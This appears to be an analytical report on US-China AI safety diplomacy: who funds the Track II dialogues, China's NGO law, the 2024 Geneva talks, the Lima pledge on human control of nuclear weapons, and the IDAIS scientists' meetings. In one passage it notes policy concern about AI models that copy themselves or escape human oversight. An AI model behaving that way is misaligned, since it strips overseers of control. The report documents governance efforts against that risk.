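The clearest public funding records are for the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Chinese and Western scientists convene jointly. The forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group in California. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the forum was becoming independent and that FAR.AI's chief executive was joining its board.

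The Packard Foundation, endowed by a founder of Hewlett-Packard, gave the forum $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026, according to the foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also made grants to the forum. Most of that organisation's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

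Other conveners depend on Western money too. HD relies heavily on grants from governments, many of them European. The Berggruen Institute, one of the two funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, was also a partner in the scientists' meeting in Venice. So a few Western donors support several of the main channels.

None of this shows that donors dictate what the experts say, but a reader in Beijing could easily find grounds for suspicion. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, whose chief executive called for tighter chip controls on China. The Packard Foundation's 2026 grant pays only for bringing scientists together to reduce risks from AI, but the foundation lists it under "Democracy, Rights, and Governance", and Chinese security officials have long associated foreign money for democracy and rights with political interference.

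### Chinese law and local partners

A foreign nonprofit needs a Chinese sponsor or partner to hold a meeting in mainland China. China's law on overseas NGOs, in force since January 2017, puts them under the supervision of the Ministry of Public Security, which also runs the police. A foreign group can register an office if an approved Chinese government body agrees to sponsor it. Otherwise it can hold a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner, such as a state agency, a public university or a registered social organisation. The partner normally has to notify the authorities at least fifteen days ahead, and the funding must go through the partner's bank account.

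The law also forbids overseas NGOs from engaging in political activities or endangering national security. Both terms are broad, so a meeting about how governments should regulate AI might or might not be allowed. Separate rules cover exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities and scientific institutes, which makes academic meetings somewhat easier to arrange.

In practice, a foreign convener needs a Chinese institution to vouch for an event in China, and that institution can refuse a topic or a guest. The arrangement resembles co-convening, except that the law requires it. Regardless of Chinese suspicion, this gives foreign nonprofits a reason to meet in Geneva or Singapore, where they don't need a partner's signature. Professors at Chinese public universities still usually need their employer's permission to travel.

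With Chinese partners, a foreign-funded group can raise sensitive subjects at a Chinese university, as the Safe AI Forum did in a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026. The forum organised it with Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) and a centre at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. According to CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), nearly twenty experts attended. Emmie Hine, a researcher at the forum, made recommendations for China's own regulation of frontier AI, and her colleague Sabrina Shih presented ways for China and the United States to verify each other's conduct. The hosts publicised the discussion.

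The forum's director, Fynn Heide, who wrote the organisers' guide with two others, led the delegation. FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide* lists earlier work at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank that Beijing sanctioned in 2021. Fudan welcomed him despite this history.

### Chinese opinion and Chinese intermediaries

There is little public evidence of what Chinese officials think of these groups, and most of the praise comes from people who work with them. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu who helps to convene the scientists' dialogues, said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as "a critical and credible source of references". He made the remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement on FAR.AI's website, but did not name a Chinese rule that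 drew on the statements.

The Fudan account of the workshop is also favourable. It credits the Safe AI Forum with helping to safeguard "the shared future for mankind", a phrase close to one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. The wording presents an American nonprofit as compatible with Chinese policy. Xinhua Silk Road, an information service of the state news agency, gave a smaller sign of acceptance in *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), which carried a photograph of the Venice dialogue and named the forum as the dialogue's organiser.

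The hostile articles of September 2026 attacked American companies and the US government, but their argument could easily extend to a nonprofit, particularly one whose donors had invested in those companies. We can also learn little from published praise about people who declined an invitation, since a scholar who distrusts a foreign-funded meeting can stay away without writing about it. The evidence shows only that some prominent Chinese institutions will work openly with these nonprofits.

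Chinese intermediaries make such cooperation easier. The best known is Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In 2024, the forum's speakers included the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Foreign experts attend as guests of a Chinese organisation, at an event the Chinese government backs. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes how the conference has also become a hub for workshops and policy dialogues, so a visitor can attend several meetings on one trip.

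Concordia also explains Chinese debates to foreigners. In its English-language newsletter, it noted that the essay on loss of control from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, for evidence that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. The institute's scholars were evidently willing to use a Western-led assessment when they found its evidence sound. An intermediary that follows both literatures can help a foreign convener identify likely participants and spot agenda items that would offend them.

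### Suspicion in Washington

American critics have the opposite worry, that these meetings help China. Cohen, writing for the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, described the Geneva talks as "covert" and Tsinghua as "CCP-backed". The underlying concern is serious. Guest and colleagues warn that experts discussing how to make a model safe may reveal how to make it more capable, because the two kinds of knowledge overlap. They suggest rules against sharing technical specifics. They also warn that outsiders may see participants as consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission.

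By September 2026 the atmosphere had worsened. According to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the Trump administration had accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on those models' outputs. Sarah Beran, a former US diplomat about to lead the nonprofit National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, told NPR that both sides feared being held back and having AI used against them as a "cudgel".

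Some participants assume that China is collecting information at these meetings and plan accordingly. For *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), DefenseScoop interviewed American participants before an unofficial meeting on military AI in May 2024. A former senior official said that someone at every meeting probably had the job of gathering intelligence on them, and that this was fine because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. The Americans met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to meet them again afterwards.

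This answer is convincing for the standards they were drafting, which covered testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. The aim was for each country to trust the other to keep a faulty weapon out of service until it was fixed. Such standards are useful only if the other side learns them. The answer is weaker for a company like OpenAI, whose staff know things that a Chinese competitor would pay for.

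Others, including former officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), argue that AI safety talks give Washington intelligence about China, offering insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may reassure a sceptical member of Congress, but Chinese readers can see it too, and it is close to what a suspicious Chinese guest already believes.

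Conveners also try to reduce suspicion through disclosure. *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, names the members of both delegations and the Chinese co-host, the China-U.S. Green Fund, for a four-day meeting in Beijing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, states in his biography that he convenes such dialogues, so readers can take his role into account when they read his essay urging the two governments to start talking about AI (Singer, 2026).

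However, Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, told NPR that people in these meetings speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. As a compromise, Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers publish only the names of participants who gain from exposure. Secrecy can also backfire. It would have been harder to call the Shaikh Group's meetings "covert" if the group had announced them, even without a guest list.

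Mixed funding is difficult to arrange. The Safe AI Forum has more than one donor, but the Packard Foundation and Coefficient Giving are both American, so having both does little for its standing in China. Chinese money would help there but would probably alarm Washington. A Chinese co-host is more practical, because a university can provide a room, staff and half the agenda without paying the foreign organiser. American critics may still object to the university, as they did to Tsinghua, but they can't accuse the organiser of taking Chinese money.

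## The official talks in Geneva in May 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, without the help of a private mediator or foundation. It is apparently the only one they have held in a third country. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel and stressed a common wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. They issued no joint statement.

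### The choice of Geneva

Biden and Xi had agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should meet. Jake Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed the plan in Bangkok in January. The South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reported that the dialogue could start within a few months. Martina and Hunnicutt wrote in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April to go ahead.

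Neither government seems to have explained publicly why the talks were held in Geneva. The White House and Chinese announcements both gave the city and date but no reason. On the day of the talks, Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, wrote that the reason was "not immediately clear". He noted that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in Geneva, would hold its annual AI conference there later that month, but the delegations came too early to attend it.

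Switzerland probably provided little more than the venue. *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI*, from the Swiss public broadcaster's Swissinfo, reports that Sullivan scheduled the meeting during his Bangkok visit and doesn't mention any Swiss role in arranging it. Neither government's summary of the talks mentions Swiss help either. Swiss diplomats may have helped discreetly, but there is no public sign that they provided good offices.

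Geneva was a practical choice because both countries keep permanent missions to the UN there, and neither delegation had to be the other's guest in an American election year. But the two governments could have met in the United States or China, since they had been working to stabilise relations for months and Blinken had visited Beijing only weeks before.

### What each side wanted

The lists of participants come from the White House and from the Chinese foreign ministry's statement, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full.

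| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration; National Development and Reform Commission; Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
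| Subjects announced beforehand | Risks and safety of advanced AI | Technological risks, global governance, "other issues of respective concern" |
| Complaint made at the talks | China's misuse of AI | American restrictions on China's AI |

American officials had set narrow limits on the talks in a press call four days earlier. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that they described the talks as an exchange of views focused on the risks of advanced systems, ruled out joint research, and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation." According to Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (2024), the two sides would also explain what they meant by "risk" and "safety".

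The Chinese announcement described the agenda more loosely. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technology's risks, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to cover chip export controls. Xinhua presented the list as agreed by both sides, while the Americans were telling reporters that the talks were about risk and safety.

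China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation used the meeting to seek a reversal of the tightening limits on technology and to propose joint research projects. The Americans had thus publicly refused both of the main Chinese requests before the meeting.

The Americans had a grievance too. Before the talks, they told reporters that China was using AI in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that they would say so in Geneva. The White House summary recorded a complaint about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no example. A Chinese official who feared that safety talks were a way to accuse China would have found some support for that in the American agenda.

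Both governments described the exchange as constructive. In its summary, reported in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. In its own summary, the United States did not mention the UN and spoke of building a global consensus on the basis that AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The two sides therefore disagreed about who should write the rules as well as about chips.

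### Competing accounts of the failure

Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes and lost them abruptly (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative involving limits on a capability "as being a trap".

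Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks failed because the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

He is probably right about the purposes, but the lists of participants only partly support his claim about the people. China sent officials from four bodies responsible for technology, industry or the internet, including the Cyberspace Administration, where Chinese companies must register many of their algorithms. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the published lists do not show how many of its members had technical training. The contrast is clearer among the leaders, since Chhabra and Center both had technology portfolios, while Yang ran the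 foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. An official with Yang's job would naturally treat AI as one part of the whole relationship with Washington, which included a major dispute over chip controls.

Ryan Hass blames poor preparation. On the Brookings podcast, he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Hass was not in government at the time, but the attendees' account of disappointed hopes supports his.

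More preparation may not have rescued the talks. China-US Focus describes months of preparatory contacts, and the Americans made it quite clear in their press call what they would refuse, so each side could have predicted most of what the other would say. Diplomats working on a joint agenda might have discovered in March that they disagreed about export controls. That would have spared the American delegation a disappointment, but they would still have had to decide whether to meet without resolving the disagreement.

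Sullivan is more positive about the talks in his January 2026 essay. He concedes that the session produced no significant results, but calls holding it an important step and says that both sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. He arranged the talks, so he has an interest in seeing them this way, and neither government's summary lists any such areas. Still, neither side expected this first meeting to produce an agreement, so it is fairer to judge it by whether it led to a second.

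Chinese accounts accept that the Chinese delegation raised export controls and treat this as entirely proper. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cites observers who said Washington's "obsession" with making AI a field of competition was holding back cooperation. Xu and Yang (2024), in the China Daily article *Talks open window for cooperation*, quote experts who welcomed the dialogue as a new platform. State media had obvious reasons to show China as the willing partner, but the chip controls gave the complaint some basis. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from Singapore, noted that Reuters had reported around the time of the meeting that Washington might extend the controls to AI software.

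The American participants also disagree about why Chinese officials dismissed the risk of runaway AI. Sullivan thinks the dismissal was largely sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board, so they found talk of losing control abstract. He believes that Xi and Wang accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested in such systems or unaware of their risks, since its technologists follow American work closely. If Remler is right, the dismissal was partly a bargaining position. Both accounts could be true, since the Chinese delegation came from six ministries and party bodies.

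### Why no second round followed

Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said in June 2024 that the United States wanted to continue the talks after Geneva. He suggested that the governments compare how they were aligning frontier systems with human values, according to China-US Focus.

The American election is the usual explanation for what happened next. In his RSIS commentary a week after the talks, Manoj Harjani warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. The Fudan paper's account of the lapsed second round fits that warning. Sullivan does not mention a scheduled round, but he says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue and that "they didn't seem particularly interested in it."

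This explains well enough why there was no second round in 2025, but not why Biden's officials held none in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and Trump's inauguration. Neither government has given a reason for the delay. The most likely reason is that the Americans had learned how little the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss the main American subject, and the Chinese had learned that export controls were closed to negotiation, so neither side had much reason to meet again soon. Even without a second round, the two presidents agreed in Lima that November on human control of nuclear weapons.

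### An attempt to find a common agenda

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents to find subjects that both governments might want to discuss. The documents include regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. The researchers collected them in April 2024, while officials were preparing for Geneva, and read them in the original languages.

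The researchers extracted 430 passages and labelled each with the risk or governance method it discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded how far the countries' positions overlapped. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but had important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
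|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside experts and interested groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; systems that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

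The strongest agreement was on ordinary product safety, which was not what the Americans went to Geneva to discuss. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was graded "moderate", but the two countries' approaches differed greatly. The test in American documents was whether a model would make it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon than it would be without AI. The nearest Chinese test listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. One 2024 version of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human oversight, but much more discussion of these risks in American documents. These differences support Sullivan's view that the Chinese reaction in Geneva was at least partly sincere.

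Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the subjects among several channels. Governments would discuss how to test models for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors. Standards bodies would take reliability and other commercial safety questions, while industry groups would handle the labelling of AI-generated content. Track II dialogues would explore newer ideas, such as special rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This division would have given the officials in Geneva a narrower subject and a better chance that both sides had something to say about it.

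The study is an imperfect guide to later talks. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had rescinded by the time the paper appeared. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently they labelled the passages. They also acknowledge that the areas of common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

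A more serious limitation is that none of the eight risks the study compared concerns access to chips, which the Chinese delegation most wanted to raise. The study shows which safety topics might interest both sides, but not how to get Chinese officials to discuss them while the export controls remain. Its authors were also based in the United States and Britain, and the lead author worked for the Safe AI Forum. A Chinese official might reasonably have wanted a Chinese institution to help choose the categories.

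### Whether the venue mattered

The two governments chose Geneva themselves and had no outside convener. Each set its own agenda, and neither has said who paid, though each presumably covered its own delegation.

A convener could have helped with some of this. It could have asked each government privately what it would refuse to discuss, then proposed separate sessions on chips and extreme risks so that chips did not crowd out the discussion of extreme risks. It could also have had the delegations exchange papers beforehand on how AI systems fail, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had done in their early rounds. American officials might then have learned before the meeting that their Chinese counterparts considered loss of control a remote problem. But two well-prepared foreign ministries could have done all of this without a third party, and the Swiss could have done it for a meeting in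 Beijing.

No host could have made the United States negotiate over its export controls. But a host who kept the subject off the agenda might have lost the Chinese delegation, since the vague wording of the Chinese announcement suggests that being able to raise "other issues" was one of China's conditions for attending.

The Geneva talks offer fairly direct evidence on whether a neutral venue eases suspicion, although it comes mostly from the American side. According to attendees, Chinese officials turned quickly to export controls even though the meeting was in a neutral city. US–China relations were improving in the spring of 2024, so this can't be explained by neutral cities getting the hardest talks.

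Geneva may have made the first meeting slightly easier to accept, particularly for the Chinese party and ministry officials who would otherwise have had to travel to Washington. There is no evidence that either side would have refused to meet elsewhere. The same delegations with the same instructions would very probably have had the same argument in Beijing or Washington.

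## Commitments made beside APEC summits in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and promised talks on AI risk. That promise led to the Geneva meeting in May 2024, where their officials argued. In November 2024, the two presidents met in Lima and agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both times they had travelled for the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. The first summit was in the United States and the second in a third country, which allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of venue with the same leaders.

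### Woodside, November 2023

The Woodside summit produced a promise to talk about AI, much less than some reporters had expected. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, cited two sources who said the presidents would renounce AI in weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Matt Murray, the American ambassador for APEC, was closer to the truth. He told the press beforehand that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).

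The two governments issued no joint text on AI. Each published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and the two described the AI talks differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) described the purpose of the government talks as addressing "the risks of advanced AI systems" and making AI safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) listed "China-U.S. government talks on AI" as an area of dialogue and cooperation, alongside a working group on illegal drugs. It did not mention risk or safety. Briefing reporters afterwards, Foreign Minister Wang Yi grouped the AI talks with climate change under "global governance", separate from the military and security items.

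This vagueness probably made it easier for both presidents to agree, but the disagreement emerged when their officials met in Geneva. At Woodside, Xi had already complained to Biden about American export controls, saying that "stifling China's technological progress" was a move to contain the country's development.

### The Lima statement

The Lima meeting on 16 November 2024 lasted 90 minutes (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*), compared with four hours at Woodside, but it produced the more specific commitment. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the two countries' readouts, describes this sentence as the one notable development in an American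 text that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the Lima meeting within a few hours. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), included the sentence on nuclear weapons but left out other parts of the American paragraph on AI. A spokesperson's longer version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included them.

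| AI subject | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and safety of AI systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control over nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Care in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The spokesperson's paragraph follows the American one almost clause by clause, so officials very likely negotiated all of it in advance. The Chinese government then chose to give cooperation more prominence than risk. The state news agency Xinhua did the same in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which put the nuclear commitment second. But Xinhua also made the commitment clearer by writing of "human control, instead of AI", whereas both governments' accounts mention AI only in the text around the words about nuclear weapons.

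The word "responsible" in the spokesperson's account suggests some movement on the Chinese side. A year earlier, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense that China often resisted endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considered the term politically charged and lacking objective meaning. In Lima, the Chinese government accepted that both countries should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

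Xi was still suspicious of American motives. The first of the seven lessons he drew from the previous four years was that containing China was "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail". He also criticised the "small yard, high fence" policy, which Biden defended. The two presidents agreed on the nuclear principle at the same meeting.

### A year of persuasion

The Americans already wanted this commitment months before Woodside, when Sullivan publicly suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit".

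Agreeing on human control over nuclear weapons proved difficult even among friendlier countries. The first version of an American declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, promised such control, but the State Department removed the promise before seeking endorsements. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, explained that many governments had welcomed the promise but that the subject needed more discussion, and she did not want it to become a "stumbling block".

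China was reluctant too. Official talks on nuclear arms had stalled, and the Geneva meeting on AI was not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), which carried a Reuters report. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter told Sullivan that China had refused only months earlier to sign a text from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan did not dispute the premise and would not explain Beijing's reasoning, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

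After leaving office, Sullivan corrected an interviewer in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) who thought the presidents had made the statement in San Francisco. He said it had taken a year to persuade Beijing, even though the statement was "the lowest of low hanging fruit." In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that if China even discussed AI and nuclear security with the United States, it would "open daylight" between Beijing and Moscow.

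That makes it harder to explain why China accepted in Lima what it had reportedly refused in Seoul. Perhaps a statement by two presidents made China an author of the principle, while endorsing the Seoul text would have meant joining a group. The Seoul text may also have included other passages China disliked. Chinese officials don't seem to have given their own account of the negotiation, so the story of American persistence and Chinese hesitation comes from the American side.

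### What the sidelines supplied

A summit sets a date that neither Washington nor Beijing can move. Officials know months ahead that their leaders will be in the same city and will want something to announce. If they disagree about wording, they have to settle it, drop it or send it up to someone who can decide. Some of the work is finished before the leaders arrive. In *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang said that the two sides had already delivered some of the Woodside summit's more than 20 results and had agreed on others during the meeting.

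The deadline in Lima was unusually firm because Biden would leave office in January and any unfinished text would pass to Donald Trump's team. A deadline has less force when another meeting is close. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they appeared to have left tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to a G20 summit in Miami the following month, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne.

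The leaders also have authority that their officials lack. The delegates in Geneva could not change their instructions. If ministries disagree about a text, a president can settle the dispute, and an approaching summit gives his staff a reason to ask him. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the "teams get their direction from the top". This fits both governments, though probably China's more, since few officials there would risk offering a new position on nuclear weapons without Xi's approval.

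Meeting beside a summit also makes it matter less who asks for the meeting. A visit to the other country's capital can look like a concession, especially when relations are poor, but leaders attending the same summit already have a reason to be there. All three of Biden and Xi's in-person meetings as presidents took place around such gatherings. The first was beside the G20 in Bali in November 2022, as Biden recalled in the White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2023). Xi had not visited the United States for six years before Woodside, and APEC gave him a reason to go that did not depend wholly on Biden.

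Chinese officials still cared about who had asked for the meetings. After Woodside, Wang stressed that Biden had invited Xi to a "standalone meeting" rather than one of the usual bilateral meetings beside APEC. After Lima, the spokesperson said that Xi had met Biden "upon request". The summit made this question of status easier to manage, because Beijing could tell its public that the American president had asked for the meeting, and Biden did not have to travel to China.

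Peru hosted the 2024 summit but had no evident part in the AI text, and it did not choose the room where Biden and Xi met. Asked why Biden had gone to Xi's hotel, Sullivan described a system he called "my turn, your turn". Xi had hosted in Bali and Biden at Woodside, so in Lima it was Xi's turn again, and the Chinese side chose the hotel. China was therefore the host of the meeting, even though it took place in a third country. Taking turns was the two governments' own way of treating each other as equals, and they followed it in both California and Peru.

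### Place, deadline and rank

The 2023 meeting in the United States produced an agreement to talk, and the 2024 meeting in Lima produced a shared principle on nuclear weapons. Of these two meetings, the one in a third country achieved more, but its location may not be the reason. The negotiators had an extra year before Lima, and Biden was about to leave office. Sullivan attributes the result to the long effort to persuade Beijing and does not mention the location as a cause.

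Woodside had a deadline and both presidents, but these were not enough to produce the nuclear pledge that newspapers expected. The Geneva talks had a neutral city and a fixed date but no leaders, and they produced no joint text. Biden and Xi spoke by telephone in April 2024 without announcing the nuclear principle, though the negotiation was then less than halfway through. The most likely explanation for the pledge at Lima is that a year of official work, perhaps helped by the Brookings–Tsinghua experts, had made a text possible, and the presidents' last meeting gave both governments a reason to finish it.

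The summit may still have helped indirectly, because Biden and Xi both already planned to attend. Biden would have struggled to arrange a special trip to Beijing, or to bring Xi to Washington, in the last weeks of his presidency. Any country hosting APEC that year, including the United States or China, would have given him the same opportunity to meet Xi, so Peru's neutrality added little.

### The value of a short statement

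Critics can reasonably object that the Lima statement committed the two governments to very little. The sentence does not define "human control" or say which steps belong to the "decision". If a computer recommended a nuclear strike and a president approved it within a minute, with no time to question the warning behind it, a human would have made the decision but relied almost entirely on the computer. The statement also did not provide for inspections. Sullivan has since pointed out that missiles and warheads have signatures that others can detect, while it is much harder to count algorithms and discover what they can do.

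The commitment was also easy to abandon. When a reporter asked whether the Biden team had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not." Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* noted that Reuters found it uncertain whether the statement would lead to more talks or any action. The promise also required little of either side, since Sullivan did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

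Sullivan defended the sentence by saying that governments have to start with basic principles. He thought it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything about it. He considered the sentence a foundation for later work but was careful not to predict that China would build on it.

Later events partly support him. The principle of human control survived a change of American president and a long gap in official talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts started from the Lima statement when they discussed nuclear weapons in Dubai a year later. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for keeping AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. Two months later in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should be involved in all major military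 operations, well beyond those involving nuclear weapons.

The Lima commitment did not necessarily lead to the Shenzhen understanding. Both governments had supported some form of human control over weapons before 2024, and Bessent presented the understanding as an achievement of Trump's trip. The understanding also has the same weakness as the Lima commitment. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Over two years the principle came to cover many more decisions, but neither government gained a way to check that the other was following it.

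The Lima meeting's effect on the schedule of later presidential meetings is easier to verify. According to the main Chinese readout, Biden noted that the two countries supported each other's bids to host 2026 summits, APEC in China and the G20 in the United States. This gave their presidents two more scheduled occasions to meet, one in each country.

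## Scientists' dialogues convened jointly by Chinese and Western figures

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue seemed to survive more because it was jointly owned than because of where it met. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a harder test of that idea because they have never had a neutral host. The scientists have met twice in China and three times in Britain or Italy, both American allies, and have published a joint statement each time.

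Two Chinese and two Western scientists started the series: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The four convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, a few weeks before Britain's AI summit. Russell's research centre, CHAI, announced the dialogue in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

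Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that first meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The four scientists attend and lend their names to the series, and the forum organises the meetings with a local partner in each city.

### Who invites and who writes

The organisers don't appear to have published a rule for dividing the invitations, but the lists of signatories suggest that the local partner has a good deal of influence over who is invited. In Beijing, where the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was the partner, its founding chairman, current chairman and director all signed. In Shanghai, nobody from BAAI signed, but five people from the two local partners did, including Yao, the dean of one of them.

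The scientists draft the statement at the meeting itself. In Venice they spent the first half of the event developing the text, then presented it to policy experts who joined for the second half (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*). The organisers publish each statement in English and Chinese, but the two versions do not seem to have equal standing. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account of the London session by Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, labels the English text the original and the Chinese text the official translation.

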